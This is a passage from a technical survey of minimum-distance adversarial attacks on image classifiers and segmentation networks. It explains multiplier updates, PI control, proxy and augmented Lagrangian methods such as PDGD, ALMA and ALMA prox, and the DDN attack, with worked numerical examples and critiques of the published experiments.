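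| Step | Distance | λ | Distance with PI control | λ with PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

λ has the correct value after two steps, but the perturbation has hardly begun to grow, so the margin is still large and λ keeps rising. By the time the attack crosses the boundary at 0.4, λ is more than twice what it should be, and it drives the perturbation on to 0.64. Then the reverse happens. λ falls too far and the attack drifts back to the correctly classified side. As Sohrabi and colleagues put it, gradient ascent accumulates the violations over time, so λ reflects the whole history of the attack and not only its present position.

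In this example, the swings shrink by about 5% per step. When η is 0.08 or higher, they don't shrink, except where the floor at zero cuts them off.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to update λ first and use the new value in the step on δ. This needs no extra evaluation of the network, and here the swings shrink by 11% per step instead of 5%. An attack can also smooth λ with a moving average, which removes jitter but responds late and so can prolong a slow swing. Augmented Lagrangian methods damp the swings with a quadratic term in the constraint.

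Ordinary momentum doesn't help, because it gives past violations even more weight. Sohrabi and colleagues tested several popular optimisers for the multipliers of a support vector machine, a classifier whose exact multipliers are known. They tuned each by grid search, and only their method converged to the right values.

That method, νPI, builds on proportional–integral (PI) control, a standard technique from engineering. Without its optional moving average, the update is

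λ ← max(0, λ + κᵢ · g + κₚ · (g − g_previous)).

The κᵢ term is the old update. The κₚ term responds to the change in the margin, so if the margin is falling quickly, it lowers λ before the attack reaches the boundary. In the last two columns of the table, κᵢ is 0.04 as before and κₚ is 0.08. The distance now peaks at 0.50 instead of 0.64, and by step 20 both variables are close to their correct values.

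A cruder method, the dual restart, resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds strictly. This stops the overshoot, but Sohrabi and colleagues warn that it resets λ wrongly when the constraint holds only temporarily, and they show that it performs badly when a constraint holds with equality at the solution. The misclassification constraint always does so unless the clean image is already misclassified, because the closest adversarial example lies on the decision boundary. With dual restarts, an attack would reset λ to zero every time it crossed into the misclassified region.

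*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that PI control of the multiplier is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. The result applies only if the optimiser takes a single first-order step between updates of λ. For attacks that take many steps on δ for each change of λ, the paper recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian method.

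### Proxy Lagrangians

The λ-player needs only the value of the constraint, not its gradient with respect to δ. It can therefore use the yes-or-no misclassification test, which gives the δ-player no useful gradient. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, used this idea to train classifiers under constraints on counts and proportions, such as a minimum share of positive predictions for a minority group. One player minimises a Lagrangian with a smooth surrogate, which they call a proxy constraint. The other sets the Lagrangian's weights using the original constraint. If both players used the surrogate, they would enforce it instead of the original constraint.

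The logistic loss log(1 + e^g) is positive for every g, so a λ-player that used it as the violation would raise λ indefinitely. Checking the predicted label instead lets the λ-player stop raising λ once the attack succeeds.

Cotter and colleagues require the proxy to be at least as large as the constraint it replaces. If the constraint is 1 while the classifier is right and 0 otherwise, the logistic loss fails this requirement for margins between 0 and 0.54, where it is below 1. Dividing the loss by log 2 fixes this, and the constant factor only rescales the weight.

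### PDGD step by step

Matyasko and Chau apply the proxy Lagrangian to minimum-distance attacks. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack, PDGD, has two weights, λ₁ for the distance and λ₂ for the surrogate, which are positive and add up to one. The δ-player minimises

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^g),

with the distance not squared. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ plays the role of c. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation, with each pixel changed by up to 0.5 on MNIST or 0.25 on CIFAR-10.
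2. Compute the gradient for δ, take a step with Adam, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Raise λ₂ if the network is still right and lower it if the network is wrong. The step acts on the logarithms of the weights, and a projection then makes them add up to one again.
4. If the new image is misclassified and closer than the stored one, store it.
5. Repeat for 500 iterations, with a moving average to smooth the weights and with step sizes that decay.

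The printed algorithm contains two errors. First, the λ-player's payoff is an indicator of misclassification, which would raise λ₂ after the attack succeeds, whereas the text says λ₂ should fall. Reversing the indicator would make the payoff zero after success and leave λ₂ unchanged, so the payoff must instead be negative after success, for example −1. Second, the algorithm initializes the stored perturbation to zero and replaces it only with one that is no larger, so a literal implementation would always return the clean image.

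With payoffs of 1 and −1 and the initial step size of 0.1, each iteration changes the ratio λ₂/λ₁ by about 10%. A tenfold change takes 23 iterations, and covering the whole range of best weights that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST, a factor of 65,536, takes about 111. Updating the logarithms of the weights makes it possible to cover such a wide range in so few iterations, and it also keeps the weights positive. Since the λ-player uses only the label, rescaling the logits doesn't affect its step size.

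The label does not indicate how far the attack is from the boundary, so λ₂ rises as quickly at a margin of 0.001 as at a margin of 2, and it oscillates when the attack is at the boundary. The decaying step sizes and the moving average limit this oscillation.

### Proximal steps for L∞, L1 and L0

PDGD needs a gradient of the distance, which causes the problems described earlier for every norm except L2. The proximal version, PDPGD, leaves the distance out of the gradient. It takes a gradient step on the surrogate alone and then applies the proximal operator of the norm, which finds the best compromise between a small norm and staying near the point that the gradient step reached:

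minimise τ‖u‖ + ½‖u − δ‖₂² over u.

Here τ is the step size times the weight on the distance. (In this part of the paper, λ stands for λ₁/λ₂, the inverse of its earlier meaning, so a larger λ now favours a smaller perturbation.) EAD's shrinkage step is the L1 case. For the two-pixel perturbation (0.24, 0.32) and τ = 0.04, the operators do the following:

| Norm | What the operator does | Result |
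|---|---|---|
| L2 | Shortens the whole vector by τ | (0.216, 0.288) |
| L1 | Moves every coordinate toward zero by τ | (0.20, 0.28) |
| L∞ | Cuts the largest coordinates to a common level, by τ in total | (0.24, 0.28) |
| L0 | Sets coordinates smaller than √(2τ), here 0.283, to zero | (0, 0.32) |

The L∞ operator lowers all the largest changes together, which avoids the oscillation that made Carlini and Wagner abandon the L∞ gradient. With τ = 0.1, for example, it would return (0.23, 0.23). For colour images, Matyasko and Chau also give an L0 operator that groups a pixel's three channels and removes the changes to all three if the largest is too small.

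For convex problems, proximal steps reduce the error in proportion to 1/T after T iterations, compared with 1/√T for subgradient steps on a nonsmooth norm. A network's loss isn't convex, so these rates suggest that proximal steps will converge faster in an attack but don't guarantee it. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the proximal operator adds little computation, at most a sort of the coordinates.

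### What the experiments isolate

Matyasko and Chau vary the number of random restarts, the number of gradient computations and the initial value of the multiplier. Restarts matter a great deal on some models, such as an MNIST network adversarially trained for L∞. The share of its images still classified correctly at an L1 distance of 2.5 fell from 65.3% with one start to 46.0% with ten and 37.8% with a hundred. A single run therefore often stops at a distant part of the decision boundary, even with an adaptive multiplier. Restarts made little difference on the ordinary MNIST network, where the figures at an L2 distance of 1 were 47.7%, 45.3% and 45.2%.

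For the gradient-budget comparison, they turned off random starts and tested their attack against five runs of projected gradient descent, one for each of five distances, with the same total number of gradients. Their attack was slow at first but overtook projected gradient descent on every model and norm once the budget was large enough. They attribute the slow start to having to find the weight and the perturbation at the same time. They tried initial multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10 and report that a different value can speed up the start.

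The experiments do not isolate the effects of the parts that distinguish the method. None replaces the logistic loss with the hinge, gives the λ-player the margin instead of the label, or removes the moving average. The comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't isolate these effects either. At an L2 distance of 1.5 on the same adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 72.9% of images correctly classified after nine runs of 10,000 steps, while one start of the new attack left 27.7%. The new attack did much better with a fraction of the computation, but the two attacks also differ in their surrogate, their starting point and the way they measure and constrain the perturbation. The result therefore shows that an attack can do without the search over c, but not how much of the gain comes from the multiplier.

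### What guarantee remains

In a convex problem, the two players can reach an equilibrium, a pair (δ, λ) where neither can do better by changing its own value alone, but a non-convex problem may have none. In the earlier example with D = δ², g = 1 − δ⁴ and δ between 0 and 2, a δ-player that always finds the exact minimum never plays the solution, δ = 1. It plays δ = 0 when λ is below 0.25 and δ = 2 when λ is above. With η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 per step at δ = 0 until it passes 0.25, then drops by 0.15 in one step at δ = 2 and starts rising again. Each cycle has fifteen steps at δ = 0 and one at δ = 2.

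Cotter and colleagues prove that if neither player could have done much better in hindsight, an iterate drawn at random is still nearly optimal and nearly feasible in expectation. The cycle fits this result exactly, with an average margin of (15 × 1 − 15)/16 = 0 and an average squared distance of 4/16 = 0.25, which is below the true minimum of 1. They also show that a mixture of at most m + 1 solutions is enough for m constraints, here the two solutions 0 and 2.

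A mixture can be acceptable for a classifier, since the user can draw one of the networks at random for each input. A mixture of images is useless to an attacker, because the draw is the clean image fifteen times out of sixteen and otherwise an adversarial example twice as far from the clean image as necessary. Averaging the iterates is no better, because the midpoint of two misclassified images may be classified correctly.

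The guarantee for proxy Lagrangians also depends on how each player learns. The δ-player needs low external regret, meaning that no single fixed choice would have done much better over the whole game. The λ-player needs low swap regret, meaning that consistently replacing one of its choices with another would not have helped much. With only two weights to choose between, low external regret implies low swap regret, so PDGD's simple update is adequate in principle. The δ-player's condition is harder to meet, because gradient descent has low regret on convex functions but a network's surrogate isn't convex. Cotter and colleagues' first algorithm assumes an oracle that finds a nearly global minimum at every step, an assumption they call unrealistic. An attacker with such an oracle could solve the problem in one call by putting a large enough weight on the hinge.

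So no theorem guarantees that PDGD comes close to the minimum distance. The check in step 4 does ensure that any stored image is a feasible point, so its distance is an upper bound on the minimum, however badly the multiplier behaved.

This is also why the attack returns the best feasible iterate rather than the last one. In the uncontrolled run tabulated above, the last iterate is 60% too far away after 10 steps and correctly classified after 20, but the crossing at step 6 gives an adversarial example at a distance of 0.412, within 3% of the minimum. In the δ⁴ example, a δ-player that moves in small steps has to pass close to δ = 1 as it moves from one end to the other, so the attack can store that point even though the game never settles there.

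Some overshoot is therefore useful. Sohrabi and colleagues judge a method by whether the constraints hold at the end, which suits network training, but an attack needs to cross the boundary only once, at a point close to the original input. If the controller were so heavily damped that the iterates approached the boundary only from the correctly classified side, the attack would have no adversarial example to store.

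### The case against fixed penalties

In their position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should stop training networks on a fixed weighted sum when one of the terms is a requirement, such as a safety threshold or a memory budget.

One is the lack of equivalence in non-convex problems, described earlier. In their cosine example, where no fixed weight works, plain descent–ascent also fails, either oscillating or stopping at an end of the interval. With PI control, descent–ascent found the right answer at every constraint level they tried.

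Penalty weights are also hard to tune. A weight sets the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, rather than the level the constrained quantity reaches, so the developer has to find it by trial and error, retraining each time. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs with different penalty weights to bring a small network to 50% density, meaning that half of its weights are active. In a second experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried came within a percentage point of this target, but 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes for the multiplier. The closest penalty weight, 2.15, gave an average probability of 75% and an accuracy of 74%, compared with an accuracy of 84% for the Lagrangian method. The penalty weights did worse partly because the grid was coarse. The multiplier settled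 at 1.83, between the grid values 1 and 2.15, and the researchers concede that a finer sweep might have found a weight that works.

The last premise is that a stated level improves accountability because others can check it, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

The paper also answers five objections to constrained training. The first is that some quantities are preferences rather than requirements, and the paper agrees that penalties suit those. The second is that penalties are convenient, but the Lagrangian method fits into the same training code and added only 5.2% and 1.6% to the running time in two tests. The third is that penalties are often good enough, but the paper replies that an acceptable trade-off does not guarantee that the requirement is met. The fourth is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, which the paper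 accepts as a reason to improve the methods. The fifth is that a network that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, but this is equally true of a network trained with a penalty.

### From training a network to attacking one input

The premise about equivalence holds for attacks that use the unclipped margin but not for those that use the hinge. Most attacks in the Carlini–Wagner family use the hinge, so the strongest theoretical argument against a fixed weight does not apply to them.

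Trying a weight takes one attack run, which requires far less computation than training a network. But the attacker still has to do a lot of tuning, because the right weight varies so much between images that each one needs its own search. An evaluation on 1,000 images therefore involves 1,000 searches, which is the best argument for adapting the multiplier during the attack.

Accountability is a minor concern when setting the penalty weight, because misclassification is easy to check. If the attacker sets the weight too low, the attack visibly fails rather than quietly relaxing the misclassification requirement. Careless reporting can still hide the failure, for example by counting a failed attack as a perturbation of size zero.

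Two of the objections to adapting multipliers in training usually don't apply to an attack on a single input. First, the constraint concerns only one image, so it doesn't have to hold on new data unless the attacker wants the example to transfer to another model. Second, the attacker can usually compute the constraint exactly. In training, developers estimate constraints from small random batches, and the noise makes the multipliers fluctuate. The margin of one image has no such noise unless a defence randomises the network's computation. The problem is still non-convex, however, so the multiplier can still oscillate.

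An attack is also a much smaller problem than large-scale training. On a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 variables and one constraint besides the box. Ramirez and colleagues recommend simple multiplier updates for large-scale training, but elsewhere they suggest richer solvers such as sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a quadratic approximation of the problem with linearised constraints. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) presents a solver of this type for PyTorch and lists the minimum-distance attack among its uses. The user supplies the distance and the constraint that some wrong class has a logit at least as high as the correct one, without having to choose a surrogate. The solver sets its step sizes by line search, so the user doesn't have to tune one for the multiplier.

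However, each iteration takes more computation. The solver uses BFGS, which estimates the curvature in a matrix with one row and one column per variable. For CIFAR-10 the matrix has 9.4 million entries, which is manageable. For Inception v3, with 268,203 variables, it would have 72 billion entries and occupy almost 290 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, so an attacker would need a version of BFGS that stores only a summary of the matrix.

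## Augmented Lagrangian attacks

A quadratic penalty alone leaves an attack short of the decision boundary by a margin of about λ*/ρ, while plain updates of the multiplier λ make the attack oscillate across the boundary. Augmented Lagrangian methods reduce both problems by combining a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell independently proposed these methods in 1969, and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar later extended them to inequality constraints such as g ≤ 0.

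### The method of multipliers

For a minimum-distance attack, the augmented Lagrangian is

D(δ) + (1/2ρ) · [max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ²].

*Practical Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Birgin and Martínez, 2007) calls this the Powell–Hestenes–Rockafellar form. When λ + ρg is positive, the form equals D + λg + (ρ/2)g², which is the ordinary Lagrangian plus a quadratic penalty. Once g falls to −λ/ρ, the term added to D becomes constant, so moving deeper into the wrong class no longer lowers the objective.

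The method repeats three steps:

1. Minimise the augmented Lagrangian over δ, with λ and ρ fixed.
2. Set λ to the slope of the added term at the margin just reached, which is max(0, λ + ρg).
3. Raise ρ if the margin has not improved enough since the last round.

The multiplier update allows ρ to stay finite. At the minimiser, the gradient of the distance cancels the gradient of the margin g times the slope of the added term. With a pure quadratic penalty, this slope is ρg, so g must stay positive for the gradients to cancel, which leaves the constraint violated. The update adds ρg to λ, so the next round needs a smaller violation to produce the same slope. When λ reaches λ*, the slope has the required value at g = 0.

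For the two-pixel classifier with squared L2 distance, the minimiser lies at a distance of (5λ + 10ρ)/(2 + 25ρ). With ρ = 1 and a starting multiplier of 0, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Distance | Remaining margin | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3704 | 0.1481 | 0.1481 |
| 2 | 0.3978 | 0.0110 | 0.1591 |
| 3 | 0.3998 | 0.0008 | 0.1599 |

Each round multiplies the error in λ by 2/27. A pure quadratic penalty would need a ρ of almost 200 to bring the margin down to 0.0008, and its curvature along w would then be about 2,500 times its curvature perpendicular to w. With the augmented Lagrangian, the ratio stays at 13.5.

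The update is the same as plain dual ascent with a step size of ρ, but the quadratic term changes the factor that multiplies the error each round to 2/(2 + 25ρ), which is below 1 for every positive ρ. Without that term, a step size of 1 would multiply the error by −11.5. A larger ρ reduces the number of rounds but makes each inner problem harder for gradient descent.

All three rounds in the table end at correctly classified points, so an attacker who stopped there would have no adversarial example. If λ starts at 1 instead, the distances are 0.556, 0.412 and 0.401, and all three points are misclassified. An attack therefore does better if it starts with a multiplier that is too high.

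### Solving the problem that no multiplier could solve

In the earlier one-pixel example with D = δ² and g = 1 − δ⁴, the solution δ = 1 was not a minimiser of the Lagrangian for any λ. At the correct multiplier, 0.5, the Lagrangian's curvature at δ = 1 is −4, and the quadratic term adds 16ρ. The solution becomes a local minimiser once ρ exceeds 0.25 and the global one once ρ exceeds 1.

With ρ = 2 and λ starting at 0, exact minimisation gives δ = 0.915, 1.014 and 0.998 in the first three rounds, while λ becomes 0.597, 0.487 and 0.502. The second round produces an adversarial example within 1.4% of the minimum distance.

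*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* states the general result that, under regularity conditions, every strict local solution has a finite threshold for ρ above which the augmented Lagrangian is strictly convex at that solution. The threshold varies by problem, and an attacker does not know it in advance.

### Penalty–Lagrangian functions

Other functions can take the place of the quadratic form. Birgin, Castillo and Martínez (2004), in *Numerical comparison of Augmented Lagrangian algorithms for nonconvex problems*, tested 65 methods built on such functions. A penalty–Lagrangian function P(y, ρ, λ) takes the constraint value y, which is positive when the constraint is violated, and has to meet four conditions:

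- Its slope in y is never negative, so a larger violation never lowers the penalty.
- Its slope at y = 0 is λ.
- As ρ grows without limit, its slope at any violated point also grows without limit.
- As ρ grows without limit, its slope at any point that satisfies the constraint with room to spare falls to zero.

The last two conditions apply when λ is confined to a fixed range of positive values. Birgin and colleagues prove convergence without the second condition, but they recommend it because it leaves a correct multiplier unchanged. If an attack had found both the closest adversarial example and λ*, a function with a different slope at zero would replace λ* with a wrong value.

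ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, uses a function called P₂ that dates from the 1970s:

P₂ = λy + λρy² + ρ²y³/6 for y ≥ 0,

P₂ = λy/(1 − ρy) for y < 0.

Its slope is λ + 2λρy + ρ²y²/2 where the constraint is violated and λ/(1 − ρy)² where it is satisfied. The table compares the new multiplier from each form when ρ = 1.

| Old λ | Quadratic, y = 0.5 | P₂, y = 0.5 | Quadratic, y = −0.5 | P₂, y = −0.5 |
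|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.145 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.125 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 200.1 | 99.5 | 44.4 |

The quadratic form changes λ by an amount that doesn't depend on λ's size, except where λ is clipped at zero. P₂ changes λ roughly in proportion to its size, which suits λ because it varies by orders of magnitude between images.

Rony and colleagues say the quadratic form was the most robust in the 2004 comparison and P₂ came second. They prefer P₂ for attacks because the quadratic form's slope was smaller in their experiments, so the multiplier rose too slowly. The attack then went longer without finding an adversarial example, which triggered increases in ρ, and a higher ρ makes success more likely but the final perturbation larger. They report no figures for this. The table partly supports their explanation, because P₂ has the steeper slope at ALMA's starting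 values, λ = ρ = 1, but the quadratic form's slope is steeper when λ is very small.

Another drawback of the quadratic form, noted in the optimisation literature, is that its second derivative jumps where the maximum switches to zero. This can make the quadratic approximations used by some inner solvers inaccurate. P₂ has no such jump, but this makes little difference for ALMA, which uses only gradients.

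### ALMA step by step

Before ALMA, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) used an augmented Lagrangian in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* to find the largest box around an input in which a network's prediction provably stays the same. Two earlier attacks, the ADMM attack and StrAttack, split the perturbation into two copies, one for the distance and one for the misclassification penalty, and use Lagrange multipliers to keep the copies equal. They still use a Carlini–Wagner penalty for the misclassification constraint itself.

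Rony and colleagues first tried the textbook method and found that it wasn't competitive. Alternating between inner and outer rounds is slow when the whole attack has only a few hundred steps, and a good rule for ending each inner round is hard to design. ALMA therefore does away with the inner loop and changes the perturbation and the multiplier together. (The paper writes μ for the multiplier.) Starting from the clean image, each iteration does the following:

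1. Compute the logits and the constraint value y, which is DLR+, the ratio of logit differences that ignores the logits' scale.
2. Compute the slope of P₂ at y with the current λ and ρ. This is the proposed multiplier.
3. Replace λ with α times the old value plus 1 − α times the proposed one, and clip the result to the safeguarding interval, from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹².
4. Take a gradient step on the distance plus P₂, using the new λ, and clip the image to the valid range.
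5. At every tenth iteration, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has not yet found any adversarial example and y is still above 95% of its value ten iterations earlier.

At the end, the attack returns the closest adversarial example it has come across.

ALMA updates the multiplier before the perturbation, the same order that damped the swings in the previous section. The safeguarding interval is for numerical stability, and its lower end also stops λ from vanishing during a long stretch of success. The textbook method typically multiplies ρ by between 2 and 100, but ALMA can use a smaller factor because it checks so often. In a run of 100 iterations, ρ can grow at most about sixfold, and it stops changing after the first success.

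ALMA uses RMSProp with momentum for the gradient step. RMSProp divides each pixel's step by a running average of its gradient's recent size. ALMA starts this average at 1 rather than 0, because dividing by a tiny number would make the first step very large.

ALMA chooses the initial step size separately for each image, so that the first step increases the distance by a preset amount ε. This ε is not the budget of a fixed-budget attack. ALMA takes the gradient of DLR+ at the clean image and finds the step size by line search and then binary search. Setting ε to about a tenth of the expected final distance works well, so the user needs a rough idea of that distance beforehand.

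The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value by the last iteration. In a run of 1,000 iterations, it shrinks by about 0.5% per iteration if the first success comes at iteration 100, and by about 4.5% if it comes at iteration 900. The later success also leaves the attack little time to shorten the perturbation.

| Setting | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
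|---|---|---|
| Averaging weight α | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Initial λ and ρ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| First increase in distance, L1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First increase in distance, L2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Rony and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets and models, although typical distances vary widely. On their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the final perturbations had a median L2 distance of 0.09, so a first step of 0.1 is longer than at least half of them. The attack can recover from such an overshoot because it stores the best example and decays the step size.

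### What the moving average does

The proposed multiplier depends on the current one, so averaging the two amounts to going only part of the way. With the quadratic form, for instance, the averaged update is

λ ← λ + (1 − α)ρy

whenever λ + ρy is positive. This is ordinary dual ascent with a smaller step size, and α = 0.9 makes the step ten times smaller.

P₂ makes the reduction more important because its increases compound. Suppose λ = ρ = 1 at the start and y stays at 1, its highest possible value, for the first four iterations. Without averaging, the multiplier λ rises to 3.5, 11, 33.5 and then 101. With averaging at α = 0.9, it reaches only 2.3. At λ = 101, the penalty far outweighs the distance term, and the attack has to lower λ again after it succeeds.

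Rony and colleagues show such spikes in a run on a single MNIST image. Without averaging, λ repeatedly jumped to high values, and each jump increased the L2 norm of the perturbation. With α = 0.9, λ had one much smaller spike at the start and then settled. The final distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with α = 0.9.

This example shows that the spikes occur and can worsen a result, here by 25%, but one image isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or how large the average gain is. The image was also harder than most, since ALMA's median distance on the same network was 1.32. Because α sets the multiplier's effective step size, we also can't tell from this comparison whether averaging is better than choosing a smaller step in some other way.

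The paper's appendix recommends an α of 0.5 to 0.9 for runs of 100 to 1,000 iterations, and 0.9 for longer ones, because too much smoothing harms short runs. A multiplier that moves too slowly may not reach a useful value in 100 iterations. The paper has no ablation of α over a test set, and none of the rule for raising ρ, the decay of the step size or P₂. The attack as a whole did well in the paper's benchmarks, but we don't know how much each part contributed.

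### What the inner loop was for

The textbook algorithm that Birgin and colleagues analyse solves each inner problem only approximately, but the permitted error must shrink to zero over the rounds. They measure the error by how far a projected gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian would move the point.

Their proof depends on the multiplier update. Because the new λ is the slope of P, the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian at the current point equals the gradient of D plus the new λ times the gradient of g. If the inner problem is nearly solved, this sum is nearly zero (or points out of the box), which is the first-order condition for a solution of the constrained problem. The rest of the proof uses the rule that the algorithm raises ρ unless the violation and the product of λ and g have both shrunk by a fixed factor.

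Any point the iterates approach is either a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, which satisfies the constraint and the first-order conditions, or a degenerate point, where no small movement within the box reduces the violation to first order. The clean image in the δ⁴ example is degenerate, so the theorem allows an attack to get stuck there. Optimisation researchers call this result global convergence because it holds from any starting point, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the global minimum.

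*On Augmented Lagrangian Methods with General Lower-Level Constraints* (Andreani, Birgin and colleagues) also allows inexact inner solutions, proves global convergence under a weaker constraint qualification, and discusses when ρ stays bounded. *On the global convergence of a general class of augmented Lagrangian methods* (Birgin, Haeser and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier framework to multipliers without a safeguarding interval.

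ALMA takes only one gradient step between updates of λ, so the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian need not be small when λ is updated. If it isn't small, the proof no longer applies, and the slope of P₂ depends on the current violation but doesn't estimate λ*. The slope becomes a meaningful estimate only if the iterates later stabilize, and ALMA has no equivalent of the inner tolerance for checking whether they have.

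*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* gives a local guarantee for single-step gradient descent–ascent on the augmented Lagrangian. If ρ is above the threshold and the iterates start close enough to a strict, regular solution, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The result assumes twice-differentiable functions and the quadratic form. It does not directly apply to ALMA, which uses P₂, RMSProp and momentum, and whose constraint is not differentiable where two classes change rank. By the equivalence proved in the paper, the previous section's PI control run, with κₚ = 0.08, was close to a single-step augmented Lagrangian attack with ρ = 0.08.

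Losing the theorem's guarantee matters less than it may seem, because even the full theorem ensures only a stationary point, and an attack needs only one good crossing of the decision boundary. In return, the attacker can fix the amount of computation in advance. Birgin, Castillo and Martínez allowed up to 12 outer rounds in their experiments. With a budget of 100 gradients, 12 rounds would leave about eight for each inner problem, far too few to solve it accurately for a deep network.

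### One multiplier per pixel

Multipliers become more valuable as the number of constraints grows, because a binary search over thousands of separate weights is infeasible. Semantic segmentation is an extreme case. The network assigns a class to every pixel and the attack has to make each prediction wrong, so a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel image from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has more than two million constraints.

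*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) extends ALMA to segmentation with an attack called ALMA prox, which gives every pixel its own λ and ρ. The attack minimises the L∞ distance with a proximal step like that of PDPGD, the primal-dual attack from the previous section. The step handles the norm and the box constraint together. It clips all changes to a common level β and finds the best β in at most 29 search iterations, each of which takes little compute.

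PDPGD also scales its gradient step differently for each pixel, but does not scale the proximal step to match. Even on a convex problem, an algorithm with this mismatch can converge to the wrong point. ALMA prox uses the same scaling in both steps.

An attack counts as successful if at least 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified. ALMA prox therefore ignores the pixels with the largest constraint violations, whose multipliers would otherwise keep rising and enlarge the perturbation for no benefit. The share of ignored pixels grows from zero to 1% at the last iteration. ALMA prox also multiplies all constraints by a common factor between 0.1 and 1, which increases by about 2% while the attack is below the 99% target and decreases by about 2% otherwise.

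P₂ also needed a change because ALMA prox starts ρ at 0.01, and the original function barely lowers λ after success when ρ is that small. At y = −0.5, the proposed multiplier would be 99% of the previous one. When y is negative and ρ is below 1, the new version uses 1 in place of ρ, which lowers the figure to 44%.

The table shows median L∞ distances for one standard network on Cityscapes, in units of one pixel level (1/255). The targeted attacks use a plausible street scene as the target. DAG, an older segmentation attack, adds up gradients until the network misclassifies enough pixels. The table's version of projected gradient descent maximises cross-entropy and uses a binary search over the budget.

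| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 14.51 |
| DAG, smaller step size | 5.95 | 10.96 |
| Projected gradient descent | failed on most images | 3.49 |

On a network trained to resist attacks, the median distance for untargeted attacks was 0.81 with ALMA prox and about 17 with DAG, the next best, so anyone relying on DAG would have thought the network about twenty times as robust as ALMA prox showed it to be. The comparison favours ALMA prox to some extent, because DAG doesn't try to minimise the distance and Rony and colleagues had to adapt PDPGD to segmentation themselves.

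On one network, they also tested the rule for ignoring pixels that resist the attack. It made ALMA prox's perturbations slightly smaller but PDPGD's larger. PDPGD's weights must add up to one, so whenever a pixel drops out or returns, the weights of all the others change and begin to oscillate. ALMA prox's multipliers are independent of one another.

Rounding to 8-bit values would erase the smallest of these perturbations, since 0.24 levels is less than half a level. According to the paper, neither ALMA prox nor the attacks compared with it produce valid 8-bit images.

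## Attacks that need no penalty weight

An augmented Lagrangian attack sets its penalty weight automatically, but it still weighs distance against misclassification. Other attacks avoid this trade-off. Some adapt a maximum distance, some use a linear approximation of the decision boundary, and some approach the boundary from the misclassified side, where every stopping point is already an adversarial example.

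### DDN: a radius in place of a weight

The wide spread of the best weights on MNIST led Rony and colleagues to stop penalising the distance. Their 2018 attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), sets the length of the perturbation directly and uses the gradient only to choose its direction. It starts from the clean image with a radius ε of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image and rescale it to length α.
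2. Add it to the perturbation, or subtract it in a targeted attack.
3. If the current image is adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the image to the valid range.

At the end, the attack returns the closest adversarial example it has found.

Suppose the perturbation in the two-pixel example is (0.5, 0), which leaves a margin of 0.5. A gradient step of length 0.1 moves it to (0.56, 0.08), and rescaling this to length 0.5 gives (0.495, 0.071). The perturbation is the same length as before, but the margin has fallen to 0.23 because the perturbation has turned toward w.

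If the attack starts from the clean image, the perturbation points along w from the first step, and only the radius changes. The table shows such a run with γ = 0.05 and no box constraint.

| Step | Radius | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 19 | 0.4171 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.3962 | No |
| 21 | 0.4160 | Yes |
| 22 | 0.3952 | No |
| 51 | 0.4007 | Yes |
| 52 | 0.3807 | No |
| 53 | 0.3997 | No |
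| 54 | 0.4197 | Yes |

The radius shrinks by γ = 5% per step until it drops below 0.4, then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One decrease and one increase multiply it by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the successful radii approach 0.4 in steps of 0.25%, much finer than γ. At step 53, the radius falls just short of the boundary, so it rises twice in a row and the descent starts again from 0.4197. By step 92, the best distance is 0.4002.

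The starting radius of 1 can waste much of a short run. ALMA's median distance on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.09, and with γ = 0.05 the radius falls below that only after 48 reductions.

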